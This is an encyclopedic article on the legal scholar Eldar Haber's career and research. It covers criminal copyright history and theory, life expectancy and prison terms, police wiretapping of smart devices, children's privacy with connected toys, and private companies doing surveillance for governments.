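# Eldar Haber: career and research in technology law and criminal law

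## Education, academic posts and present role

Eldar Haber is a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, in Israel, who studies how criminal law and privacy law respond to new technology. As of July 2026, the university lists him as an associate professor in its Faculty of Law and co-director of the faculty's Haifa Center for Law and Technology (HCLT). In 2025 he won a Consolidator Grant, a mid-career award from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of investigator-led research. HCLT's *New Grant* puts its value at about €2 million over five years. The grant funds RecodingJustice, a comparative study of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) in criminal justice.

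Haber wrote *Criminal Copyright* (2018) and co-wrote *Academic AI* (2025), a book on the use of generative AI in scholarly work. He has also published more than two dozen articles, most of them in American law reviews. Eldad Haber, a computational mathematician, is a different person.

### Degrees and doctorate

Haber studied law and psychology at the same time at the University of Haifa, earning a bachelor's degree in each and a master's in law with a specialization in law and technology. The university dates all three degrees to 2008, though *Eldar Haber*, a Tel Aviv University profile from about 2014, gives 2007 for the law bachelor's. He joined the Israeli bar in 2009.

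He also worked at Haifa as a teaching assistant and as HCLT's coordinator. His paper on online advertising and the right to privacy took second place in the 2008 Aladdin award, a competition for student work, and HCLT printed it in a booklet the next year. It was his first publication, and he spent most of the following decade on copyright rather than privacy.

Haber then did his doctorate at Tel Aviv University's Zvi Meitar Center for Advanced Legal Studies from 2011 to 2014. His supervisor was Michael Birnhack, a scholar of copyright and privacy who had taught at Haifa before moving to Tel Aviv in 2007. In his CV, Birnhack (2026) gives the thesis title as "Criminal Copyright". The term refers to the rules that make some copyright infringements crimes, punishable by fines or prison, as well as grounds for a private lawsuit. Haber reused the title for his 2018 book. Birnhack dates the supervision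 from 2009, two years before Haber says the doctorate began, but he lists a master's thesis in the same entry, which probably explains the gap.

He published steadily as a doctoral student. *The French Revolution 2.0* (2011) dealt with "three strikes" policies, which cut off or restrict the internet access of people who repeatedly infringe copyright. *Copyrights in the Stream* (2012) was about webcasting, and *Copyrighted Crimes* (2014) asked whether copyright should protect illegal works. The last two each won Tel Aviv's Cegla Prize for student papers. Federal district courts in Texas and Florida cited *The French Revolution 2.0* in *Mick Haig Productions v. Does 1-670* and *AF Holdings v. John Doe*, both copyright suits against unnamed defendants. Haifa's biographies of Haber mention citations by US federal courts without naming any.

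### Harvard, Haifa and Amsterdam

In 2014, while his dissertation was under review, Haber returned to HCLT as a postdoctoral fellow and coordinated the Haifa law faculty's Cyber Forum. HCLT works on information technology law. It has taken on postdoctoral researchers, published student papers and hosted applied projects. Birnhack records a 2006 grant for two projects there on Creative Commons, the standard licenses authors use to let others reuse their work.

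Haber was affiliated with Harvard University from 2015 to 2018, first as a postdoctoral fellow and then as a faculty associate at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research center that studies the internet's effects on law, politics and social life. Some of the center's outside scholars keep their posts elsewhere. Haber's conference record suggests that he spent the academic year 2015–16 mostly in the United States. He took part in a United Nations meeting in New York on terrorism and online platforms in December 2015, and in January 2016 he presented *Privatization of the Judiciary* at both Harvard and Boston College. By that summer he was giving talks in Jerusalem and Haifa. His faculty associateship overlapped with his job at Haifa, and he gives both affiliations in *Copyright Criminalization in Israel*, an abstract from those years.

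His rank is hard to follow in English. The author note in the same abstract lists him as "Associate Professor (Senior Lecturer)", which in Israel are two different ranks. Israeli universities have four main ranks: lecturer, senior lecturer, associate professor and full professor. Birnhack, for example, became a lecturer at Haifa in 2001 and a senior lecturer with tenure there in 2004, then an associate professor at Tel Aviv in 2010 and a full professor there in 2014. A tenured senior lecturer has roughly the same standing as many American associate professors, so some Israelis add an American title to their Israeli one, but they do not agree on which. Sitbon (2020), at Zefat Academic College, uses "Assistant Professor" for senior lecturer.

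Haber was probably a senior lecturer when he used the double title, since Sitbon's CV also puts the Israeli rank in brackets after the American one. An early profile on the site of the Center for Cyber Law and Policy (CCLP), the University of Haifa's *Prof. Eldar Haber*, also uses the double title. By July 2024 the faculty's own profile, the University of Haifa's *Prof. Eldar Haber*, listed him as "Associate Professor (tenured)" without the lower rank, so he had probably been promoted in the Israeli system by then. The University of Haifa now gives his Hebrew title as *profesor haver*, which unambiguously means associate professor. He may well have received tenure before the promotion, as Birnhack did.

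His roles at Haifa's two technology-law centers have also changed. The Israel Institute's *Niva Elkin-Koren* lists Elkin-Koren, a copyright scholar and former dean of the law faculty, as the founding director of both. She was still running HCLT in August 2018, when Cambridge University Press printed her endorsement of Haber's *Criminal Copyright* (2018) next to one from Birnhack. Haber later took over, and the faculty listed him as director in July 2024. In February 2026 and again in July, the University of Haifa's *Prof. Eldar Haber* gave his title as co-director. The most likely explanation is that a second director joined him, though the Hebrew biography still has "head of the center" further down.

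CCLP researches cyber law and policy and funds projects by Haifa scholars. Haber had four of its grants between 2017 and 2020, two of them shared with the computer scientist Dan Feldman. He gave CCLP as an affiliation during his Harvard years, and both an undated CCLP biography by the University of Haifa and the faculty profile of July 2024 list him as a member. The faculty had dropped the membership from his biography by February 2026. The Haifa Center for Law & Technology's (HCLT) *Prof. Eldar Haber* still listed it in September 2026, but that one-sentence entry omits his directorship of HCLT and looks out of date. His membership is therefore well documented up to 2024 but doubtful after that.

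From 2023 to 2025 Haber was also a visiting researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, whose research includes copyright, privacy and the regulation of digital media. He had spoken at the university's law faculty in 2016 on "digital rehabilitation", which concerns people with criminal records whose past can still be found online, and returned in 2019 for a European privacy conference.

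### Awards and grants

Haber's best-known prize is the 2017 award for the best privacy paper in Europe from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a body for people who handle data protection in companies and governments. He won it at the European edition of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (PLSC), where academics discuss one another's drafts. According to PLSC's *Honors & Awards*, the IAPP sponsored a prize at the American conference from 2011 to 2019 for work that joined theory and practice, until PLSC ended the arrangement to protect its independence. Haber is not among the American winners because his award was European.

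Haifa gives the year and the conference but not the title of the winning paper. *Digital Expungement*, on erasing criminal records when the internet keeps copies, is a reasonable guess, but only a guess. It is the only paper in his selected list of talks that he presented in Europe in 2017, at Tilburg in May.

Haber's other major prize is the Cheshin Award (Haifa also spells it "Chesin"), in the category for young scholars. A foundation named after Shneur Zalman Cheshin, an Israeli Supreme Court judge, gives it together with the law faculty of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to the University of Haifa's *Dr. Maayan Sudai is a recipient of the Cheshin Award* (2023). Haifa's English biography dates Haber's award to 2021 and the Hebrew one to the academic year 2020–21. He was not among the scholars honored in January 2021, since the Hebrew University's invitation shows that the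 ceremony was for the previous academic year's winners.

His research grants track his changing subjects rather closely:

- In 2016 the Israeli law review *Hukim* paid for work on criminal copyright in Israel.
- CCLP supported studies of privacy in an "always on" society (2017), connected toys (2018), and the wiretapping of household devices and private biometric identification (both 2019–2020).
- The UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific commissioned a study of AI in the public sector in 2018, which Haber wrote with Karni Chagal and finished in 2019.
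- The German-Israeli Foundation gave him a young researcher's grant for "The Internet of Children" (2019–2020).

The European grant is on another scale, and it asks for a kind of research that his earlier work had mostly not involved.

### From statutes to field research

Much of Haber's work concerns the line between civil and criminal law. In a civil case, one party sues another, and a claimant who wins usually gets compensation or an order that the other side stop. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine paid to the state, prison and a criminal record. But the two overlap. In *Explaining Criminal Sanctions in Intellectual Property Law*, Manta (2019) quotes the criminal law scholar Erin Sheley as saying that both redress a kind of wrong. Manta adds that criminal justice rests on a mix of retribution, denunciation and utilitarian aims, some of which conflict.

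An Israeli bill of 2016 would have made it a crime to infringe, for profit, a copyright owner's rights to broadcast a work or make it available online. Copyright owners could already sue over such infringement, but the bill would have allowed the state to prosecute and punish infringers. In his abstract on the bill, Haber traces the criminal provisions back through British legislation and then tests the proposal against theories of when a state may criminalize conduct. He concludes that criminalization was "not always justified" in Israel and that legislators should revisit it.

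That is doctrinal research with a historical side. Doctrinal research works from statutes, court decisions and legal principles rather than newly gathered data. Researchers can use it to show that a statute has a gap or that two rules contradict each other, and to argue for a better rule. They cannot use it to find out how often the police use a power, or whether a judge notices that software drafted part of a file. Those questions require field research, through interviews, observation or internal records from the people and institutions concerned.

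Haber's work falls into three overlapping groups. The earliest is the historical and doctrinal study of criminal law, which runs from his student articles on copyright to his 2018 book and expanded in 2016 and 2017 to include punishment and criminal records. The Berkman Klein Center announced the book to its community in *Criminal Copyright* (2018).

By then he had started writing about surveillance and private power. In 2016 he published *Governance by Proxy* with Elkin-Koren, on governments that act through private companies online, and wrote alone on companies that take over the work of judges. Around 2018 his main subject became the internet of things, meaning everyday objects, such as toys and speakers, that carry sensors and send data online. *Toying with Privacy* and *The Wiretapping of Things* appeared in 2019, and *The Internet of Children* in 2020. His method changed little, as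 he still interpreted statutes and cases but now applied them to devices that the legislators had not foreseen, though his collaboration with Feldman added a computer scientist's view of how to measure privacy.

AI first appeared in Haber's work with the UN report of 2019 and became more central with *Racial Recognition* (2021), an article on racial bias in police use of software that identifies people. Later articles covered facial recognition in predictive policing (2023, with Rotem Kadosh-Nussbaum) and a duty to notify people of bias (2024, with Shai Stern). Haifa's July 2024 profile listed his interests as cyber law, intellectual property with a focus on copyright, privacy, civil rights and criminal law, and did not mention AI. By February 2026, Haifa's description of him listed AI first. With RecodingJustice, his method also changes, from making proposals in law reviews to comparing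 how criminal justice institutions in different legal systems take up generative AI.

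## Historical and doctrinal work on criminal copyright and punishment

In his 2018 book *Criminal Copyright*, Haber asks how copyright infringement became a crime and when, if ever, it should be one. His two case studies are the United Kingdom and the United States (Haber, 2018, *Introduction*). He thinks legislators have gone too far, and he titled the last chapter before the conclusion "The Future of Criminal Copyright and How to Stop It".

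### How infringement became a crime

Criminal copyright started in Britain with the Fine Arts Copyright Act of 1862, which protected paintings, drawings and photographs. Haber describes the criminal provisions up to the 1970s as scattered, usually limited to particular types of work, and with fairly light penalties. After that, legislators in many countries repeatedly extended the criminal rules to more works and more kinds of conduct, and raised the punishments.

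The US Congress passed its first criminal provision in 1897. Copyright owners had complained that they could not enforce their rights against performances in places that were hard to locate, according to Marcowitz-Bitton, Fischman-Afori and Billauer (2023), in *The Future of Criminal Enforcement of Copyright*. Haber divides the American history by technology. He puts the acts of 1897 and 1909 in a "low-tech" phase, starts an "analog high-tech" phase with the Sound Recording Act of 1971, and starts a "digital high-tech" phase in 1992. These are the main steps in both countries:

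| Year | Statute | Main change | Longest prison term, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1897 | Musical Public Performance Right Act (US) | Covered unauthorized public performance of plays and music, if willful and for profit | 1 year |
| 1909 | Copyright Act (US) | Covered willful infringement for profit of copyrighted works generally | 1 year |
| 1911 | Copyright Act (UK) | Covered knowing trade in infringing copies of works generally | None; 2 months for a repeat offense |
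| 1982 | Piracy and Counterfeiting Amendments Act (US) | Made large-scale copying of records and films a felony | 5 years |
| 1988 | Copyright, Designs and Patents Act (UK) | Restated the offenses in a new general act | 2 years |
| 1992 | Copyright Felony Act (US) | Extended felony penalties to all types of work | 5 years |
| 1997 | No Electronic Theft (NET) Act (US) | Allowed felony charges without a profit motive | 3 years where there is no profit motive |
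| 1998 | Digital Millennium Copyright Act (US) | Covered breaking digital locks for gain, and trafficking in tools to do so | 5 years |
| 2002 | Copyright, etc. and Trade Marks (Offences and Enforcement) Act (UK) | Raised the maximum for commercial dealing | 10 years |
| 2005 | Family Entertainment and Copyright Act (US) | Covered recording films in movie theaters | 3 years |
| 2017 | Digital Economy Act (UK) | Raised the maximum for online infringement from 2 years | 10 years |

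The NET Act was probably the biggest change in criminal copyright law, because it exposed ordinary internet users to felony charges. Congress passed it after a federal court dismissed the case against David LaMacchia, a student who had let people exchange commercial software online but made no money from it. Goldman's *A Road to No Warez* (2003) examined the act and the trade in pirated software that it targeted.

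Criminal copyright also spread between countries. Israel acquired it with the British act of 1911, and Israel's own 2007 copyright act left the old criminal penalties almost intact. Later, treaties pushed countries to adopt criminal penalties. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to have them for willful copyright piracy on a commercial scale. Haber traces the same process through the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime and two later trade agreements. One was the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which a few developed countries negotiated in secret and which never came into force. Bitton, in *Rethinking the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement Copyright Criminal Enforcement Measures*, finds that ACTA's criminal provisions merely mimic American law.

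### Reasons inside and outside copyright law

Some of the reasons Haber gives for this growth arise within copyright law, where he treats criminal penalties as part of a general expansion of owners' rights. New technology made copying easy, the internet made works available across borders, and many people saw little wrong with copying. Owners sued, made private agreements with other companies, put digital locks on their works and sought tougher legislation. Haber also points to the political power behind the expansion and the habit of describing copyright as property, which makes infringement sound like theft.

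Outside copyright law, Haber looks at the general growth of criminal law, legislators' responses to technology, and other kinds of intellectual property. He compares copyright with trademarks and patents in both countries. Patent infringement is still not a crime in either country, so a general wish to punish infringement of intellectual property cannot by itself explain the criminalization of copyright infringement.

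How much each reason mattered is harder to judge, because copying technology, the industries' lobbying and the wider criminal law all grew over the same decades. A history of the statutes can show that a reason fits the sequence of events even if it doesn't show that legislators would have acted differently without it.

### When infringement should be a crime

Haber builds his test from theories of criminalization, which set limits on what a state may punish, and checks it against the purposes of copyright. An action has to pass four stages:

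1. **Harm and wrongfulness.** Does the infringement cause financial or social harm, and is it wrong?
2. **Public interest.** Does the state have a substantial interest in preventing it?
3. **Efficiency.** Would a criminal penalty advance that interest, and could something short of criminal law do the job?
4. **Consequences.** Do the benefits of making it a crime outweigh the drawbacks?

The second and third stages resemble limits proposed by the philosopher Douglas Husak, whose work Haber discusses at length. The order of the stages matters because proof that piracy costs the film industry money satisfies only part of the first stage.

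Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues collect the usual objections to punishing someone who downloads an album for personal use. The loss is hard to measure, because the downloader might never have bought the album, and some scholars think owners exaggerate their damages. Much of the public does not see the download as wrong. Criminal penalties may also deter people from lawful uses, such as quotation or parody, when they are unsure what is legal. Harm and wrongfulness are much easier to establish when someone sells thousands of pirated discs, and most of the academic dispute is over personal use.

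Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues concede that the argument from public opinion is weaker than it looks. People may think infringement is acceptable partly because they see it go unpunished. If so, legislators who wait for public disapproval before punishing anyone could wait indefinitely.

The third stage is the hardest for criminal copyright to pass in the United States, because the civil remedies are already severe. An owner can usually claim between $750 and $30,000 without proving actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Owners can also have material removed from online platforms without going to court. These alternatives also have drawbacks. According to a YouTube report that Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues cite, 60% of the takedown claims that users disputed in the first half of 2021 ended in the user's favor.

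The strongest argument for criminal penalties is deterrence. Manta points out that a would-be thief knows he may escape punishment, so he may be willing to risk an occasional fine. Other scholars say that organized crime groups run some piracy operations, and a civil judgment may do little to stop them. Both points can be considered at the third stage of Haber's test, but someone has to show that prison works where damages fail.

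Michael Geist, a Canadian scholar of internet law, calls the book "the definitive examination" of how copyright enforcement and criminal law have merged. Cambridge University Press, the publisher, printed his comment as an endorsement, which is weaker evidence than an independent review.

### The criminal copyright gap

Haber's *The Criminal Copyright Gap*, published in the Stanford Technology Law Review in 2015, is about the gap between criminal copyright legislation and its enforcement. Legislators had greatly expanded criminal copyright, which should have led to more prosecutions, but Haber wrote that "the current reality is that criminal prosecutions are scant" (quoted by Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues). He returned to the gap in the fourth chapter of his book, where he compares practice in the two countries.

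The American figures that Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues assemble largely support his view. The US Department of Justice filed 110 new copyright and trademark cases against 140 defendants in 2007, but only 40 cases against 59 defendants in 2012. For copyright alone, they report that cases fell from 45 in 2014 to 36 in 2015, 12 in 2017 and 4 in 2018, then rose to 17 in 2019 and fell to 7 in 2020. The average prison term for copyright and trademark offenses together fell from about 14 months in 2011–2016 to 11 months in 2016–2020, although the average minimum under the federal sentencing guidelines rose from about 24 months to 31 over the same decade.

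These numbers are rough. The 45 copyright cases reported for 2014 exceed the 40 reported for copyright and trademarks together in 2012, so either prosecutions rose for a while or the figures cover different things. Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues also give 197 convicted offenders for 2012, more than three times the number of defendants charged that year, and a second source they cite lists 8 copyright cases in 2017 instead of 12. Prosecutions are clearly rare, but the decline may be less steady than Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues suggest.

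They say prosecutions are rare partly because infringers can hide their identities, which makes cases expensive to bring, and they cite Haber's article among the literature on such obstacles. They also think civil remedies and cheap legal services have made prosecution less necessary. Goldman, writing about the NET Act, blamed the government's failure to enforce it seriously, tight budgets, and the public's limited knowledge of the law. The Department of Justice prosecuted only commercial or systematic infringers, although critics had feared that prosecutors would use the act against children and other small-scale infringers.

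In December 2020 Congress widened the gap on the legislative side by passing the Protecting Lawful Streaming Act, which made it a felony to run certain illegal streaming services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten for a repeat offense. The act's sponsor, Senator Thom Tillis, said such services cost the US economy nearly $30 billion a year. Prosecutors charged seven criminal copyright cases in 2020. The prosecution figures end that year, so they cannot show whether the act led to more prosecutions.

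A low number of prosecutions does not prove that criminal penalties fail. Prosecutors might bring few cases because the penalties deter infringement, because legal streaming has reduced piracy, or because they have more serious crimes to deal with. Haber's method can show how the law grew and whether legislators' reasons for it are consistent. To find out whether a penalty deters, researchers would have to compare infringement with and without it. Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues cite studies that found little deterrent effect, though they admit that the effect is difficult to measure. Goldman believed that the NET Act had not changed the amount of infringement.

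### Cutting off repeat infringers

Haber had already written about deterrence as a doctoral student. Haber (2011), in *The French Revolution 2.0*, took France as the leading example of a three-strikes policy. A copyright owner who detected infringement reported the user's internet address to a new public authority, HADOPI. HADOPI sent the user a warning by email after the first report and by post after a second within six months. After a third report within the following year, the case went to a judge, who could fine the user and suspend internet access for two months to a year. The user had to keep paying the internet provider during the suspension.

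In June 2009 France's Constitutional Council struck down an earlier version of the law, citing freedom of expression and the presumption of innocence, and required that a court impose the sanctions. In October it approved a revised version that gave this role to a judge.

Haber's economic analysis was more favorable to the three strikes policy than his conclusion. He reasoned that users multiply a penalty by their perceived chance of getting caught, so a user who puts that chance at one in a thousand will treat a €1,000 fine as a cost of €1. Legislators and copyright owners had mostly focused on the size of the penalty. The warnings in three strikes could also raise the perceived chance of getting caught, and Haber thought the policy might prove efficient in the long run. But he also cited a consultancy's estimate that disconnecting 500,000 users in Britain would cost network operators €180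 million in revenue and bring the music industry only €33 million.

He opposed the policy anyway because of its effects on privacy, fair procedure and free speech, and because it shifted power from users to copyright owners. He also saw it as another step toward treating copyright as criminal law. He proposed a more proportionate version and concluded that no country should adopt the existing version, "at least not yet". When he wrote, no country had reported a disconnection. In July 2013, France removed the power to cut off file-sharers, according to WIPR's *France relaxes ‘three-strike’ piracy scheme* (2013). That fits his doubts about the penalty, though the warnings continued, and French and EU courts have since found legal defects in the system.

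### Copyright in illegal works

Copyright and criminal law also overlap when a work is itself the product of a crime. American copyright law protects any original work fixed in a tangible form, whatever its content. In *Copyrighted Crimes*, Haber (2014) points out that this includes child pornography and snuff films, which record real killings. Their makers can profit from sales and may be able to collect damages from people who copy them.

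The book chapter *Copyright Protection of Illegal Works* gives several good reasons for copyright law to ignore a work's content. Copyright law has no mandate to censor. Denying protection to illegal works could also discourage lawful ones, and someone would have to decide which works to exclude, which would be difficult.

Haber's later proposal addresses part of this objection with a high threshold. In a 2018 paper in Hebrew, he suggests that legislators let courts take away copyright where the harm from a work considerably and conspicuously exceeds its contribution to human knowledge. Courts could also transfer control of the work to the victims of the crime. That could help a victim more than abolishing the copyright, because copyright law lets anyone copy a work that has no copyright, while a victim who controls the rights can demand that websites remove it. Judges would still have to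 weigh a work's value, which is easy for a snuff film but much harder for, say, a documentary that uses illegally recorded footage.

### Longer lives and the weight of a prison term

In *The Meaning of Life in Criminal Law* (Rutgers Law Review, 2016), Haber argues that rising life expectancy makes prison terms less severe, much as inflation makes fines less severe. Legislators sometimes raise fines to keep up with inflation, but Haber argues that they have failed to notice the effect of longer lives on prison terms.

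For example, two people might each receive a ten-year sentence. One would otherwise have 20 years left to live, so the sentence takes half of that time. The other would have 50 years left and loses a fifth. A court would have to impose 25 years to take half of the second person's remaining life. Under life imprisonment without parole, however, the second person loses more, 50 years compared with the first person's 20.

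Haber applies this to whole populations over time, arguing that as Americans live longer, fixed terms lose some of their force, while life without parole and the death penalty become more severe. He thinks this matters under both main theories of punishment. On a utilitarian view, which justifies punishment by its benefits, fixed terms deter less than they used to. On a retributive view, which asks what an offender deserves, the punishment gradually becomes disproportionate to the crime. He reviews US life expectancy since independence and proposes what he calls modest solutions.

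The analogy between prison time and money is open to question. Inflation reduces what each dollar buys, but a year in prison still takes a whole year, and someone who expects to live to 90 may dread it just as much as someone who expects to live to 70. Haber's argument depends on measuring a sentence as a share of the offender's remaining life. If judges applied that measure to individuals, they would have to give women longer terms than men for the same crime, because women live longer on average. Legal theory cannot establish whether potential offenders think of sentences this way, because that is a question about behavior. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Much of the historical rise in life expectancy came from fewer deaths in childhood, so the years left to an adult offender have grown by less than the figures at birth suggest.

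Alstott, Gluck and Rusyn (2025), in a chapter of *Law and the 100-Year Life*, expect that much longer lives will probably bring longer sentences and less rehabilitation. They see this as a danger because it would entrench mass incarceration. A legislator could use Haber's reasoning about fixed terms to justify those longer sentences, but would then also have to reconsider life without parole.

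## Legal analysis of surveillance, connected devices and private enforcement

From about 2016, Haber wrote less about what the state may punish and more about how it watches people, often with help from companies. Nearly all of this work is still doctrinal, and most of it concerns American law.

### Police access to household devices

In *The Wiretapping of Things* (2019), Haber considers what police can get from smart speakers, televisions, fitness trackers and similar devices. He calls a device "always-on" if it constantly collects data or, like Amazon's Echo speaker, constantly listens for a phrase that activates it. When he wrote, Amazon and Google said they stored only what users said after the activating phrase and discarded other sound almost at once.

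The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that it did not cover wiretapping, because agents could tap a phone line without entering anyone's property. The Court reversed its position in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Under the test from *Katz*, police carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable. A search usually requires a warrant, which a judge grants if there is probable cause.

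In the 1970s the Court made a large exception, the third-party doctrine. People who give certain information to a company, such as a bank or a phone company, lose their constitutional protection for it, and police can get it from the company without a warrant. This is a problem for users of smart speakers, because everything they ask the device goes to a company. The Court began to narrow the doctrine before Haber's article appeared. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required police to get a warrant for historical records of a cellphone's location.

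Congress has added its own rules, which are strictest for live interception:

| What the police want | Statute | What they generally need |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or messages as they happen | Wiretap Act, 1968 | A "super-warrant" |
| Numbers dialed and similar data, as they happen | Pen Register Act, 1986 | A court order that is easier to get |
| Stored messages or files | Stored Communications Act, 1986 | A warrant, or in some cases only a subpoena or a lesser court order |
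| Basic account details | Stored Communications Act, 1986 | A subpoena |

A murder investigation in Arkansas shows how hard it is to apply these rules to a smart speaker. A man had died in a suspect's hot tub, and smart water meter data showed such heavy water use that investigators thought the suspect had washed blood off his patio. In late 2016 the prosecutor also demanded whatever the suspect's Amazon Echo had recorded that night. Amazon provided his account information and purchase history but refused to provide recordings, citing First Amendment free speech protections, its customers' privacy and the breadth of the demand.

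The Stored Communications Act is hard to apply to Echo recordings because it covers only two kinds of service. One lets users send and receive messages, as email does, and police need a warrant for messages that the provider has stored for 180 days or less. The other stores or processes customers' data, as Dropbox does, and the act lets police get that data with a subpoena or a lesser court order if the user gets notice. Haber thinks the Echo probably fits neither description. Amazon keeps recordings for too long to count as a mere carrier of messages, and it uses them for more than storage and processing. An Echo can also send email, answer questions and work as an intercom, so its classification might depend on the use.

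If the act does not apply, the suspect's privacy depends on whether a court follows *Katz* or the third-party doctrine, and on how willing the company is to cooperate. No court settled the question in Arkansas, because the suspect agreed to release the recordings. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charge.

Police need a super-warrant to listen live through a device. To get one, they have to show probable cause for one of a list of serious crimes, explain why ordinary methods have failed or would fail, limit how much irrelevant conversation they pick up, and have a senior official approve the application. Haber thinks police could probably get one for at least some household devices. In 2003 a federal appeals court refused to let the FBI listen through a car's built-in communications system, but only because the tap would have disabled the car's safety features.

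The practical barriers may be higher than the legal ones. Federal law requires phone companies to build networks that police can tap, but it does not generally require the same of device makers. Congress could extend the requirement, though any access built for police is also a weakness that hackers can exploit. Haber notes that police could instead exploit existing flaws, which would create no new ones, but he worries about how judges would supervise this.

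His best argument for a stricter rule is a comparison with hidden microphones. Police who want to bug a room have to get inside, hide the device and avoid discovery, which takes time and money. In 2017, only seven of the more than 2,000 intercepts that American police installed were for face-to-face conversation. The difficulty protected privacy, though no legislator had planned it. That protection disappears when people buy the microphone themselves and put it in the kitchen.

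Haber therefore proposes an "ultra-warrant" for live access, which judges would grant only rarely and after considering which sensors the device has and how sensitive their data might be. Police would have to stop recording when the conversation was irrelevant, could not use what they heard against people outside the investigation, and could keep the data only for a limited time. They would also have to show that the tap would not weaken security for other users. Legislators would review whether such taps helped to solve crimes and abandon them if they did not.

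The proposal depends on what counts as a "thing". A phone on a bedside table has a microphone too, and Haber reports that a federal appeals court accepted in 2012 that police could activate one under an ordinary wiretap order if they asked for that power specifically. There seems little reason to give a smart speaker next to the phone more protection. Haber answers that people need phones but can do without smart speakers, and will stop using the speakers if police can listen in. That is a reason to worry about the market for speakers, but it hardly justifies protecting phone users less. He also concedes that ordinary web browsing often reveals more than a smart washing machine does. A rule based on the sensor and the place, whatever the device, would probably serve his purpose better.

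The ultra-warrant would also have made no difference in Arkansas, where the prosecutor wanted stored recordings, or in the other prosecutions Haber describes, which used stored data from fitness trackers and a pacemaker. His proposals for stored data are less specific. He wants courts to cut back the third-party doctrine, and he would apply wiretap safeguards to stored recordings if devices ever recorded everything, because police could then get a conversation minutes after it ended. He also warned that police might search many devices for one suspect's voice, an early sign of the interest in recognition technology that led to *Racial Recognition*.

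It is unknown how often police listen through household devices. When a journalist asked the FBI whether it had wiretapped an Echo, the bureau would neither confirm nor deny it. Haber's case for new safeguards therefore rests on what the statutes allow.

### Toys and children's data

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13, according to *Children's Privacy*, a guide by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. When Congress passed the law, it had in mind websites that collected children's details for marketing.

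The connected toy Hello Barbie recorded a child's speech when the child pressed a button, while the doll My Friend Cayla was always on. In *Toying with Privacy* (2019), Haber accepts that such toys can be fun and even educational, but he worries about hackers, about toy companies collecting data on children's lives, and about children growing up thinking that constant monitoring is normal. Public Citizen's *Connected Toys Are Raising Complicated New Privacy Questions* describes a breach at the toy maker VTech in which criminals accessed the personal information of 6.4 million children.

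The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, treats connected toys as online services, so the statute covers them. The larger gap is in devices not sold as toys. COPPA applies to services that are directed at children or that knowingly collect children's data, and a living-room speaker may meet neither condition, even if a six-year-old talks to it every day. This gap is the central subject of Haber's *The Internet of Children* (2020).

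In the first article, Haber called for a recalibration of children's privacy law. By the second, he doubted that recalibrating COPPA would achieve much. The Regulatory Review's *Can Privacy Regulations Outsmart Smart Toys?* (2022) explains that he still advised legislators to widen COPPA's scope if they kept the American approach of separate privacy laws for separate sectors. But he questioned that approach and looked for help from the market, social norms and technical design.

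A wider COPPA would still rely on parental consent. *Children's Digital Privacy and the Case Against Parental Consent*, in the Texas Law Review, argues that this model is bad doctrine and bad policy. Haber's own work on toys supports the criticism, because he lists parents among those who might misuse a toy's recordings and thinks the monitoring could damage a child's relationship with them. Parental consent doesn't address these risks, and it doesn't help a child who visits a friend whose parents own a smart speaker.

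The FTC has since partly addressed the problem by revising its COPPA rule in 2025. Among other changes, the rule now protects biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, which matters for toys that listen. But the statute itself limits COPPA to child-directed services and knowing collection of children's data, so only Congress can close the gap that Haber identified in 2020.

In 2022, a team at Indiana University applied the existing rules to a sample of smart toys and tested some of them in a laboratory. They too found the law inadequate, and they identified poor security and hidden data collection in particular products.

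### Companies doing the state's work

Police do not always need an order, because a company may agree to help. *Governance by Proxy* (Elkin-Koren and Haber, 2016) examines partnerships between governments and companies in surveillance, cybersecurity and law enforcement. In their account, the early commercial internet had shifted power from traditional institutions to users. Governments no longer knew how to protect public safety and national security on open networks, so they turned to the online intermediaries that held the data. One example is PRISM, the National Security Agency program for collecting data from American internet companies, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

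The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, and courts do not generally apply it to private parties. In the leading case, *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals had broken into a man's safe and desk and taken his papers, which then reached the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let the government keep them because no official had taken part in the theft.

A company can lose this immunity if it acts as the government's agent. Courts look at how far officials compelled or encouraged the search and whether the company had reasons of its own. A polite request that the company could have refused may not be enough. Suppose, then, that police ask a smart speaker company for a week of someone's recordings and it agrees:

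1. The company may count as a volunteer, so the Fourth Amendment does not restrain it.
2. The third-party doctrine may mean that the user had no protected expectation of privacy in the recordings anyway.
3. The Stored Communications Act restricts voluntary disclosure by the two kinds of service it covers, with exceptions for emergencies and some other cases. If the speaker company is neither kind, the restriction does not apply.

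The user then has only state law and the company's privacy policy to rely on. Each rule has a defensible purpose, and someone would notice the gap only by reading the rules together.

Haber mentions legal immunity as an incentive for companies to cooperate and the fear of losing customers as a reason to refuse. Slobogin (2023), in *“Volunteer” Searches*, writes that police can now ask companies for, or buy, much of what they used to obtain through physical searches or subpoenas. The problem extends beyond policing. Metzger, in *Privatization as Delegation*, considers the doctrine "fundamentally inadequate" for a government that hands so many of its programs to private bodies.

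Some scholars would go further and apply the Fourth Amendment directly to the companies. Gray (2024) argues that the amendment was always meant to cover private searches, and that its restriction to state agents stems largely from the defense of racial segregation. In a companion article, *Is Google a State Agent* (2024), he argues that powerful private entities that conduct surveillance have taken on roles that once belonged to governments and should face the same limits. Friedman (2025) responds to the historical argument. Even if Gray is right about the history, courts would have to decide which companies are powerful enough to be covered, and whether a bank that checks its customers' payments for fraud is conducting a search.

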